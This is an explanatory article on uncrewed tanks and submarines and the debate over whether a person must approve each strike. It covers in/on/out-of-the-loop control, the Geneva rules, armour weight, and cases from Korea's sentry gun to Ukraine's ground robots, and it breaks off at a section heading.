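# Uncrewed tanks and submarines, and whether a person must decide each strike

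## What uncrewed combat vehicles are and which decisions are in dispute

An uncrewed combat vehicle is an armed vehicle with nobody aboard. Older documents use the terms "unmanned" or "uninhabited". The best-known examples are aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper drones, which carried missiles over Afghanistan while their operators sat in Nevada. Armies and navies have also built uncrewed vehicles that drive, float or dive.

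There are two disputes about uncrewed tanks and submarines. The first is whether, as a matter of engineering and tactics, the reasons for taking the pilot out of an aircraft also apply to the crew of a tank or submarine. The second is moral, legal and strategic. With nobody aboard, a person elsewhere can make every decision to shoot or leave some to software, and governments, lawyers and officers disagree about which decisions a person must make.

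### The argument for leaving the pilot out

Pilotless attack aircraft are almost as old as military aviation. The foreword to Clark's *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* dates the American ones to the First World War, when the Army Air Service ordered 25 Kettering Bugs, small biplanes that flew a preset distance and then fell on the target with their explosives. The modern argument took shape around 2000, while Boeing was assembling the prototype that became the X-45. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilotless Plane Pushes Envelope for U.S. Defense* (2000), advocates promised that the aircraft would cost much less, perform better in some respects and reduce the risk to American pilots.

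When defenders shoot down an uncrewed aircraft, no crew member is killed or captured. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UCAVs Move Toward Feasibility* describes removing the pilot as the final step in a longer Pentagon effort to keep pilots away from air defences, which had already led it to back stealth aircraft and weapons that crews could launch from far off.

The pilot's body also limits what an aircraft can do. A hard turn drains blood from the head, and even a trained pilot in a pressure suit blacks out at around nine times the force of gravity, though engineers could build wings that withstand more. Pilots also get tired, while an uncrewed aircraft can stay up until it runs out of fuel or a part fails.

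An uncrewed aircraft can also omit the features that keep a pilot alive and informed. A page on military aircraft by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists a nose shaped around a person, a large canopy, displays, and a system to control the cabin environment. Without these, FAS estimates, a combat aircraft could be about half the size of a conventional fighter and a third to a quarter of the weight. FAS also notes that combat aircraft typically spend 80 percent of their useful lives on training and keeping pilots in practice, so designers have to build them to last longer than combat alone would require. Operators of an uncrewed aircraft could do much of their practice on a simulator, so the aircraft would not need to last as long. These figures date from the design stage, when estimates of weight and cost are usually too low.

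The National Research Council's *Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (2000) describes two competing motives for building uncrewed aircraft: to fly missions that no piloted aircraft could, and to spend much less over the aircraft's life. These motives do conflict, because an aircraft that turns harder and stays up longer than any piloted one is unlikely to be cheap.

Congress almost immediately applied the same reasoning to ground vehicles. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, recounts that the defence authorisation act of 2000 called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The argument that hard turns can make a pilot faint doesn't apply to tanks. Removing the crew might still save lives, increase endurance and free up space, but these arguments need evidence from tanks and submarines.

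### Steering, finding the way and firing

Someone or something still has to drive an uncrewed vehicle and operate its gun, and different people or systems can do the two jobs. One example is MAARS, an American tracked robot from the 2000s that weighs about 350 pounds and carries a machine gun.

In remote operation, the simplest set-up, a soldier at a safe distance watches through the robot's cameras, steers it and fires its weapon over a control link, the radio or cable connection that carries pictures to the soldier and commands to the robot. With satellite navigation and software that finds a route to a point on the map, the robot can move autonomously while the soldier still decides every shot. MAARS could work this way, according to Lin and colleagues. So could the Predator, which flew itself to a set of coordinates while a distant operator kept the final decision to release a missile.

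The reverse is also possible. Suppose the soldier drives the robot to a crossroads by hand, parks it, and switches on software that fires at any armed person the cameras pick out. (MAARS had no such mode.) The robot could not navigate by itself, but it would be an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had such a weapon for decades in Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a fixed mount on a ship's deck. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit. Lin and colleagues add that it runs in full automatic mode only as a last line of defence and does not go looking for an enemy.

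The word "autonomous" is therefore unclear unless we know what the machine does by itself. *Heavyweight Contender*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the plans for the X-45, says that a later model would find new air-defence threats and "autonomously attack them", but also that an operator, watching perhaps three to five aircraft at once, would have to consent before any of them released a weapon.

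Governments have added to the confusion by defining "autonomous weapon" in different ways. France has reserved the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, which no known weapon can do. A state that uses this definition can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it has. In September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts came closer to ordinary usage when it described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator.

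### A person in, on or out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon can fire without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the weapon fires and nobody can intervene. A weapon with a person on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, because it needs no approval to fire, and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 classes it as one.

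The difference between having a person "in" the loop and "on" the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. An operator may be distracted, overwhelmed by alarms or cut off by jamming. The weapon will then hold fire if it needs approval, but shoot if it needs only the absence of a veto.

A veto can also come too late. Velez-Green (2015), who argues for supervised sentry guns in *The South Korean Sentry*, describes two ways to halt a gun that has picked the wrong target: a remote signal, sent by wire or radio, and a switch on the machine itself. He says either would prevent a massacre, but accepts that they might not save the first people the gun fired at, since the operator would probably not see the mistake coming.

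### Firing, deployment and strategic decisions

People who want to "keep a human in the loop" often have different decisions in mind. In a border war, for example, a government might decide to resist an invasion by force. A brigade commander might then send six armed robots into a valley from 4:00 to 6:00 a.m., with software set to attack tanks. At 4:37, one robot's camera might detect a shape with a turret.

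The government has made a strategic decision, which is to begin, widen or end a war, or to use nuclear weapons. The commander has made a deployment decision, which is to send a weapon into a given area, for a given time, against a given class of target. The remaining decision is the firing decision, which is whether to attack a particular object at a particular moment.

Someone who wants a person to approve each shot is concerned with the decision made at 4:37. Another person may accept the commander's order as enough and sincerely say that a human is in control, since a human chose the valley, the hours and the kind of target. A third might let machines make both decisions and insist only that no machine may ever start a war or launch a nuclear missile. All three can use the slogan, and evidence against one position may not count against the others.

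Diplomatic texts tend to preserve the ambiguity. The UN experts' report of September 2026 calls for human control and judgement over autonomous weapons, but allows people to exercise that control directly or indirectly, including through measures they take before or during the weapon's use. Someone who believes a commander's order is sufficient human control could accept this wording without changing their position.

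Much older weapons already separate the decision to deploy from the decision to fire. Someone decides to lay a naval mine, but nobody decides whether to fire on the ship that sets it off. Lin and colleagues don't call a mine a robot, because a simple trigger does nothing like thinking. Still, anyone who holds that a person must approve every attack has to account for mines.

### The rules of war

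The legal arguments in the debate are based on a few rules that apply to all weapons, set out in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction:** fighters may attack only other fighters and military objects. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- **Proportionality:** an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
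- **Precautions:** an attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.
- **Protection of those out of the fight:** nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to fight, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

These are very different problems for a machine. Telling a tank from a lorry depends largely on sensors and pattern recognition. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian deaths against, say, the loss of a bridge, and the protocol doesn't specify how to compare them. Lin and colleagues also ask designers whether a robot will recognise a wounded soldier and hold its fire. This is difficult because a man lying still behind a wall may be bleeding or taking aim, and human soldiers get this wrong too.

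The protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the valley, that could mean the commander at four o'clock or whoever should have been watching at 4:37, and much of the legal dispute is about which of them had the duty.

### Ground robots before software could drive

Armies tried to take crews out of ground vehicles long before there was any question of a machine choosing its targets. In the 1930s the Soviet Union developed the teletank, a small tank armed with a machine gun. A crew in a second tank nearby controlled it by radio. The Red Army used teletanks against Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 and again when Germany invaded in 1941.

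Britain built a radio-controlled version of its Matilda tank in 1941, partly to draw fire from hidden anti-tank guns. It cancelled an order for 60 because converting the transmissions cost too much. From 1942, Germany fielded the Goliath, a low tracked carrier with 60 kilograms of explosive. Its operator steered it to the target through a cable and blew it up there. The Goliath was slow, expensive, poorly protected and dependent on its cable.

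All of these were remotely operated, and the control link, the cost or the terrain did much to limit them. Autonomous movement over land came only in the mid-1980s, when a vehicle from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, drove itself on and off roads at useful speeds. By 2005, robots in a DARPA competition were crossing part of the Mojave Desert by following a list of coordinates over terrain their designers had not seen.

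Armed robots reached Iraq soon afterwards, with soldiers firing the guns. In April 2008, early reports claimed that several SWORDS robots, the lighter predecessors of MAARS, had turned their machine guns on friendly troops without a command. Later reports denied this and acknowledged only malfunctions during development and testing. That December, Lin and colleagues still thought the full story had not come out. Ground robots have since become a regular part of the war in Ukraine.

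### The Korean sentry gun

The argument over machines that might choose whom to shoot is older than today's artificial intelligence. In the mid-2000s, South Korea unveiled an armed guard robot for its border with North Korea. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reports that, according to the Commerce Ministry, the robot could sound an alarm and fire rubber bullets or a machine gun when it detected suspicious movement. Samsung Techwin built the robot, called the SGR-A1.

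The gun is stationary, which was a large part of its appeal. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) points out that the engineers could therefore ignore the problems of power, communications and traction that mobile robots face. Velez-Green writes that its low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software find people up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can issue a spoken warning and recognise some gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands. Its machine gun reaches 800 metres.

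The software could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Because the demilitarised zone is so heavily fortified, the designers treated every person inside it as an enemy. The decision to deploy the weapon there therefore replaced thousands of separate firing decisions, and it is only as sound as that assumption. North Korean soldiers have defected on foot across the border. Their safety would depend on whether the software correctly recognised their gestures of surrender, and a wounded man who could not raise his hands might have no way to signal to it.

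Velez-Green thinks the gun should be able to fire with a person only on the loop. He argues that an operator who must approve every shot can lose track when attackers come in waves or at several points of a 250-kilometre line, and that even a short delay may let a sniper get away. A defence that reacts faster is harder to overrun, so it should deter an invasion. Campaigners against such weapons fear that robots will instead make war easier to wage and therefore more likely. His reply is good for fixed, short-range guns on a border that civilians do not cross, but it barely applies to a tank that can drive across that border.

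It is unclear whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. Lin and colleagues state that either a soldier can fire the gun or the robot can, in a fully automatic mode, but they cite no source. Velez-Green quotes Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, as saying in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". He takes "should" to imply that the robot could make it. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same of a gun with no automatic mode. Velez-Green also lists several news outlets that reported an autonomous function, though they may have been repeating one another.

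Samsung denied it, telling *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. A spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. If so, the denials prove little, but they are not evidence that the mode exists, and he concludes that "we cannot be sure". A gun with an automatic mode and one without it could have the same cameras, mount and machine gun, and differ only in a setting that no outsider can inspect.

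## The case for taking crews out of tanks

The reasons for taking pilots out of aircraft all apply at least partly to tanks, except the one about hard turns. The argument about lives applies fully, because losing a tank with nobody inside costs only money. The argument about endurance applies partly. The Hoover Institution (2026) points out that ground robots don't tire, eat or need medical evacuation. But a tank crew can stop, switch off the engine and take turns sleeping, so a crew limits a tank's time in the field much less than a pilot limits a flight.

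FAS expected simulators to save on training, but that saving is doubtful. Although armies wear out tanks in training too, steering a ground robot requires a close understanding of the terrain, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), and the robot's operators may need more time outdoors than drone pilots do.

The space a crew takes up in a tank needs armour around it, and that armour weighs far more than a pilot's canopy and displays.

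### The weight of armour around a crew

A fighting vehicle's armour surrounds whatever has to survive a hit. *Method of Estimating the Principal Characteristics of an Infantry Fighting Vehicle* (Gillingham and Patel, 2013) estimates the volume of the protected space, works out the surface area around it, and then calculates the weight of the armour that the expected threat requires over that area. It allows 1.1 cubic metres for each working crew member and 0.85 for each seated passenger.

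If a designer halves the volume of an armoured compartment and keeps its shape and armour thickness, the armour weighs about 37 percent less, because surface area varies as the volume to the power of two-thirds. For example, a cube of 8 cubic metres has a surface area of 24 square metres, while a cube of 4 cubic metres has one of 15.1 square metres. In steel 10 centimetres thick, the larger shell weighs about 18.8 tonnes and the smaller one about 11.9.

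Removing the crew may not halve the volume that the armour has to protect. Four people need 4.4 cubic metres, which is more than half of an 8-cubic-metre compartment, but Gillingham and Patel also put fuel, the drive train and equipment inside the armour. If the whole protected space is 16 cubic metres, taking out four people reduces it by just over a quarter and saves about 19 percent of the armour.

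The saving also depends on the vehicle's shape. Roads and transport ships limit its width and height, so designers mostly adjust its length. Halving the length of the 2-metre cube removes a third of its surface area but none from the front, where a tank's armour is thickest. But a lighter vehicle can use a smaller engine and suspension, which saves more weight.

Steeb, Brendley and colleagues (1991) compared several tank designs in *An Exploration of Integrated Ground Weapons Concepts for Armor/Anti-Armor Missions*, a detailed study for RAND, an American research organisation. The designs had the same large gun and, as far as possible, the same protection. The estimated weight was 55 tons with two people in the hull and a remotely operated gun above them. A third person in the hull added 5.5 tons and 30 inches of length. A more conventional tank, with a driver in the hull and two people in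 the turret, came to 74 tons. The American M1A1 of the time weighed 63 to 66 tons. The designs existed only on paper and were meant for a war against the Soviet Union, which dissolved within the year, so the differences between them are more useful than the weights.

A tank with its crew of three in the hull came to 60.5 tons, while one with two of the three in the turret came to 74. The crew's position affected the weight more than whether there were two or three of them. A designer can get much of the weight saving by moving the whole crew into the hull.

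Tank builders have been moving towards uncrewed tanks for decades. Soviet designers replaced the soldier who loads the gun with a machine, which left a smaller turret to armour (European Security & Defence, *Changing tracks*, 2024). The manufacturer KNDS has since shown a Leopard 2 with nobody in the turret and three people in a compact compartment (Fiorenza, *Eurosatory 2024*, 2024). The next American Abrams is also to have a crewless turret and weigh much less, according to UNITED24 Media's *America's next Abrams tank goes crewless in the turret and much lighter*. A tank with no crew is therefore best compared with these designs, and removing the remaining crew would save less armour and weight than a comparison with today's tanks suggests.

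With nobody aboard, though, a designer can also make the armour thinner, or leave it off and accept that the enemy will destroy the vehicle. The Hoover Institution puts a typical Ukrainian ground robot at about $24,000 and cites a manufacturers' association's calculation that a brigade could buy 77 of them for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. But most of these robots are carts. They are cheap because they lack heavy armour, a large engine and a big gun, and the two-thirds power explains little of the price difference.

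### Rough ground, repairs and reloading

Ground vehicles face obstacles that aircraft mostly avoid. Washington Monthly (2026), whose reporter Tamar Jacoby watched a Ukrainian unit at work, lists mines, mud, snow, craters, abandoned vehicles and loose fibre-optic cable from aerial drones. Small vehicles have the most trouble. A robot three feet long may have to drive around a puddle that would not affect a tank.

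RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) gives obstacles as its leading objection to robots in infantry combat, since most robots run on wheels or tracks, whereas soldiers can climb, jump and wade. This is a good argument against replacing infantry but a weaker one against taking the crew out of a tank, which already runs on tracks and gets no help from its crew in crossing a wall. The commentary also notes that jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt control links, and this objection does apply to a crewless tank.

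Software that can drive cross-country would reduce the dependence on those links, but it has been slow to develop. In November 2026, UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reported that a robot of the Ukrainian National Guard had driven nearly 20 kilometres without its operator intervening. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to make a three-dimensional model. Supply robots can often use a known route like that, but a tank in an attack usually can't.

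Crews also do a lot besides driving and shooting. They refit thrown tracks, clear jammed guns, load ammunition and keep watch at night. A tank may stay out for days, while an aircraft returns to its mechanics after each mission. Steeb and colleagues, who wanted smaller crews, still found a third crew member useful for maintenance, emergencies and working round the clock. Even the crewless turret of the next Abrams may need people nearby. According to UNITED24 Media, the turret's Javelin missiles must be reloaded by hand, which could force the crew to climb out.

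Unlike aircraft, tanks go forward with infantry to take and hold places such as villages. Somebody then has to search cellars, take prisoners and deal with the people who live there. A Ukrainian official quoted by Small Wars Journal said a human should keep the decision to fire because children and elderly people are present.

### Russia's Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9, which Russia tested in Syria, is one of the few crewless vehicles near a tank's size that an army has tried in a war. It carries a 30-millimetre cannon, machine guns and anti-tank missiles, and is designed to be operated from up to three kilometres away. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, presented the test results at a conference in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises them in English.

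Among low-rise buildings, the operators could control the vehicle only from 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The rollers and suspension springs had problems. Operators could identify targets through the sights only up to two kilometres away, and the cannon was unreliable and could fire only when the vehicle was standing still. btvtinfo (2019), a blog that translated the presentation, lists six delays or failures of the gun, eight faults in the missiles' launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight.

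Bendett says the losses of control made the vehicle practically useless. That may be too harsh a judgment of the short losses, since we can't work out a failure rate without the hours of operation, but an hour and a half without control would be disastrous near the enemy. The other faults are less relevant to the question of crews, because weak springs and a gun that can't fire on the move would hamper a crewed vehicle too. A crew would, however, have some chance of clearing a jammed cannon on the spot.

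Anisimov concluded that uncrewed ground vehicles would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using them once, against fixed and well-defended targets, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby. Military Periscope (2019) reported the following January that Russia had accepted the Uran-9 into service anyway. His timetable now looks too pessimistic, because ground robots were fighting in Ukraine well before the ten years were up. His advice on using them has held up much better, as Ukrainian units now drive robots into Russian bunkers and detonate them there.

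### The American Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army planned a whole family of robots in 2019. They would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, with operators riding in other vehicles nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) gives the three intended versions:

- **Light:** up to 10 tons, with missiles or other limited weapons. The Army would accept losing it in combat.
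- **Medium:** 10 to 20 tons, with enough firepower to defeat light and medium armour, and better able to survive.
- **Heavy:** 20 to 30 tons, with a weapon that could defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle, and as likely to survive as a crewed vehicle.

The Heavy version would have tested the armour argument directly, since it was supposed to survive as well as a crewed vehicle at less than half the weight of an M1A1, but the Army never reached that stage. In January 2020 it announced contracts for four Light and four Medium prototypes. By August 2023 it had postponed the Medium to concentrate on the Light, and in its budget documents of March 2024 it reduced the family to a single vehicle on a common chassis.

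Software kept causing problems. After a test of off-road driving in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". Companies complained that the Army was assembling its robot piece by piece and relying too heavily on its own driving software. Some officers conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions.

Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition by March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, but Army leaders were already listing the programme among possible budget cuts. On 1 May, Major General Glenn Dean emailed his staff that development would stop. An Army source said the service did not want to commit to one supplier and "pay almost $3 million per copy".

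The cancellation counts against the hope that removing the crew makes an armoured vehicle cheap, but it doesn't show that a robotic tank can't work, because the reasons given were cost and dependence on a single company. *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that in July 2025, senators who wanted to rescue the work set aside $19 million for six more vehicles, which is also a little over $3 million each.

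The Army soon asked industry for a much simpler robot. The request, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), called for one costing less than $650,000, about a fifth of the price of the cancelled one. It had to carry more than 2,200 pounds, keep up with soldiers on foot and be able to follow them or guard an area by itself, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Seeks Ground Drone Prototype for Brigade-Level Support*. In the summer of 2026 the U.S. Army chose four companies to build prototypes that breach minefields and obstacles, and six for robots that resupply infantry. Much of the American effort has thus moved from fighting alongside tanks to carrying supplies and clearing mines and obstacles.

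### Ukraine's supply robots

Ukraine first used uncrewed ground vehicles for transport. From the spring of 2024, simple models about the size of a garden cart took food, water and ammunition to soldiers at the front and brought back the wounded, according to Washington Monthly. By then aerial drones were attacking almost anything that moved near the front, and lorry drivers had little chance of getting through.

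The robots still mostly carry supplies. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes the vast majority of missions as simple logistics runs. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) cites a BBC report that robots delivered up to 90 percent of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. A Ukrainian colonel told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the figure for his own brigade was 70 percent. But robots carry out no more than 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News, even though saving the wounded is one of the main reasons for having them.

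President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of at least 50,000 ground robots for 2026. By July the Defence Ministry had contracted more than 22,000, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). SOFX's *Army's new robotics hub seeks dual role UGV for resupply* (2026) gives a total of 25,000 for the first half of the year. Neither figure shows how many robots reached the front, because both count contracts rather than deliveries. The manufacturer DevDroid charges about $30,000 for a robot and $50,000 for one with a heavy machine gun, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

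The mission counts come from several officials and are not entirely consistent. The Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026) includes a total that Zelensky gave in a speech in April. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, supplied two of the monthly counts.

| Period in 2026 | Missions | Who gave the figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
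| January | 7,511 | Defence Ministry | Kyiv Independent |
| January to mid-April | over 22,000 | Zelensky | Washington Examiner |
| March | over 9,000 | Fedorov | SOFX |
| April | over 7,000 | Fedorov | CEPA |
| January to July | 66,300 | Defence Ministry | Censor.NET |
| October | 31,398 | Defence Ministry | Kyiv Independent |

Fedorov's April figure may be a partial count or belong to another month, because it would mean that use fell after March in a year when use was otherwise growing fast. The overall growth is hard to doubt, since October's total was more than four times January's.

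These numbers leave out the robots that never arrived. Units log their successful missions and earn points to buy equipment, so they have a good reason to record every success. The ministry also claimed that robots had saved lives "more than 22,000 times", apparently by counting every mission as a life saved, but some of those trips would surely have ended safely with a soldier at the wheel.

### The machine gun that held a position for 45 days

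The best-known defensive operation involved a single robot with a heavy machine gun. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says the robot held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers there. The Atlantic Council and Washington Monthly date the operation to late 2025, while Small Wars Journal dates it to summer 2025.

People were involved throughout. Operators controlled the gun by radio from a shelter two and a half miles behind the line, according to Washington Monthly. Aerial drones constantly watched the position, spotted Russian movement and passed targets to the operator, according to Small Wars Journal. The robot also needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. If it drove back for them, something else, perhaps the drones, had to cover the position each time.

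The account of the operation comes from the unit that carried it out, which had good reason to advertise its success. But the claim is modest. A remotely operated gun can deny the enemy a crossroads for weeks if drones find its targets and technicians keep it running. That spares the soldiers who would otherwise have sat in a trench there. The operation provides little evidence about tanks, whose value depends on moving under fire.

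### Positions taken without infantry

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky announced that uncrewed systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody. Experts consulted for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) regarded the statement as mainly a public-relations move.

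He didn't say which operation he meant. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points to one by the Khartiya brigade of the National Guard, while Fakti.bg's *More, faster, more deadly! Ukrainian combat robots are already retaking territory* (2026) attributes the operation to the 3rd Assault Brigade. Ukraine's Arms Monitor (2026) notes that reports of operations with only uncrewed systems go back to the summer of 2025. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones. CEPA also reports that robots and drones cleared a strongpoint near Kupiansk in February 2026. So there is decent evidence that such attacks happen, but rather little that the one in April was the first.

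Washington Monthly has the fullest account of one such attack. In the summer of 2025, a unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade called NC-13 struck a Russian dugout with aerial drones and ground robots until the men inside held up a cardboard sign asking to surrender. Drone operators watched on camera as the Russians walked out along a dirt road. Once they were lying face down, a Ukrainian soldier came forward to take them prisoner. People steered every machine in the attack, but nobody had to storm the dugout.

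Many missions go worse than that. Jacoby spent a night in NC-13's operations room while three robots, each carrying enough explosive to destroy a small building, drove towards a Russian bunker. A mission commander, three operators and a navigator spent about five hours on the mission. A few kilometres from the target, a single Russian drone hit two of the robots, and the explosion destroyed the third.

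The hub's commander dismissed this because he had lost machines, not soldiers. But five people had spent a night on three robots. RAND says that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. The robots do move people out of danger, which may justify the extra operators for a country short of infantry.

NC-13 says that 75 percent of the robots reach their targets and complete their missions, but an officer quoted by the Lowy Institute says that in some conditions they fail to arrive four times out of five. Both could be true, because so much depends on the weather, the route and the drones overhead. No independent count exists to show which figure is more typical.

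### Operation Vivaldi

In the late summer and autumn of 2026, the Third Army Corps used ground robots in Operation Vivaldi, a much larger offensive near Lyman, in the north of Donetsk region. The corps's commander, Andriy Biletskyi, says his troops recovered 277 square kilometres, a total given in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). By the end of the third of the operation's four stages, the corps was claiming more than 15,700 robot missions, according to Fakti.bg.

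Some robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove in and exploded. Heavy aerial drones carried other robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. For well-protected positions, the corps filled old Soviet armoured personnel carriers with explosives and steered them in by remote control. These carriers were the closest thing to crewless tanks in the operation, but each could be used only once. Robots also laid and cleared mines, brought supplies and evacuated wounded soldiers.

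Crewed vehicles were also decisive. Robots cleared mines and destroyed bunkers, but infantry then had to ride in and hold the ground. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) emphasises this and gives most of the credit to those soldiers and their armoured trucks. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the trucks got through because Ukraine had gained the advantage in the air. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports the institute's assessment that Ukrainian armour reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack.

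If that assessment is right, Vivaldi is weak evidence for crewless armour, because crewed vehicles could also advance when Russian drones were out of the way. Where those drones are flying, robots may not fare much better than people. Russian channels published footage that they said showed 28 Ukrainian robots attacking near Lyman in late October, two weeks after Vivaldi ended. They claimed that Russian aerial drones stopped all 28, but Defence24 found no Ukrainian confirmation. Russia's robots face the same danger. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that its aerial drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026).

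### Support for the infantry, or a replacement

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, calls Vivaldi the first generation of "Robotic Ground Combat", in which armies use ground robots in large numbers for everything from scouting to close combat (Ryan, 2026). He has recommended such robots to Western armies since 2018. He also thinks Vivaldi showed that Ukraine can still attack and manoeuvre in the east, and that this matters as much as the territory it recovered.

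The Ukrainian commander Biletskyi thinks units that make full use of robots could need 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told CEPA that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. Her company has a commercial interest in higher demand, but her estimate still suggests that Ukraine's goal of 50,000 is far too low to replace most of those soldiers.

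RAND expects robots to have their greatest effect for the foreseeable future in supporting roles such as supply runs, evacuation and mine clearing, where small, cheap machines have an obvious advantage. It gives less weight to their successful attacks. In his Atlantic Council article, David Kirichenko argues that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground, especially when small groups of Russians get into towns. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who accepts that robots already reduce casualties but thinks the technology can't yet replace people at scale. Kirichenko is more hopeful in his later article for CEPA, but he still considers infantry necessary.

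Almost nobody in this debate predicts an army without infantry. Ryan says that Ukraine's robots are joining the older combination of infantry, armour and artillery, not wholly replacing it. NC-13's own deputy commander told Washington Monthly that no machine can read a battlefield as a soldier can. A cut of 30 percent would leave most of the infantry in place. The main disagreement is over Biletskyi's figure of 80 percent, for which he gives no date.

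The sceptical articles date from January and April, before Vivaldi, and they underestimated how soon robots would go in ahead of the infantry in a large attack. But they were right that soldiers would hold the ground afterwards, and most of the missions counted are still deliveries. Testing even the 30 percent figure would require comparing how many soldiers, including operators, technicians and drone pilots, similar brigades need per kilometre of front with and without large numbers of robots.

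## The case for taking crews out of submarines

Removing the crew saves more in a submarine than in a tank, because a submarine has to carry or make everything its crew needs to stay alive, while a tank crew can open the hatch for air and climb out to sleep. But a submerged vessel is often out of contact with its base, so with nobody aboard, there may be no one who can approve a shot.

### What a crew costs a submarine

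A submarine's crew needs oxygen, equipment to remove carbon dioxide, fresh water, food, bunks, a galley and room to move about. All of this must fit inside the pressure hull, the sealed shell that keeps the sea out. At a depth of 300 metres, the water presses on each square metre of hull with a force of about 300 tonnes.

Removing living space saves a larger share of the weight of a submarine's pressure hull than of a tank's armour. Halving a tank's protected space saves only about 37 percent of the armour. But a wider pressure hull also has to be thicker to withstand the same depth, so its weight is proportional to its volume. With the same shape, material and diving depth, halving the space inside roughly halves the hull's weight.

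Crew quarters also make a submarine heavier. A submerged submarine must weigh as much as the water it displaces, so each cubic metre of air in the quarters needs about a tonne of machinery or ballast elsewhere to offset its buoyancy. Without a crew, designers can seal the electronics in small containers and let seawater fill much of the rest of the hull.

In *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels*, a student paper for the Canadian Forces College, Turner (2021) argues that the crew limits what navies can do under water more than any other factor. A submarine has to keep its crew dry and supplied with air, food and water, which he says restricts how deep, how far and for how long it can travel. He adds that the work harms submariners' health, citing a 2017 study of Korean naval personnel. That study looked at them at a single point in time, so it can't establish that submarine service made anyone ill.

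Some navies can't find enough submariners. Canada has four Victoria-class submarines, each with a crew of 48, but Turner reports that it had enough trained people to crew only one. An unnamed officer told him this by telephone in May 2021. A navy that short of people might want crewless submarines even if they cost as much as crewed ones.

Navies also have to prepare to rescue a crew from the seabed. Submarines have escape hatches and suits, and some navies keep small rescue craft that can dock with a sunken submarine. None of this helps if the submarine sinks so deep that its hull collapses. A fighter pilot can often eject, but a sinking submarine may kill its whole crew. The argument about saving lives is therefore at least as strong for submarines as for aircraft, and the arguments about space and life support are clearly stronger.

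### Time at sea and money

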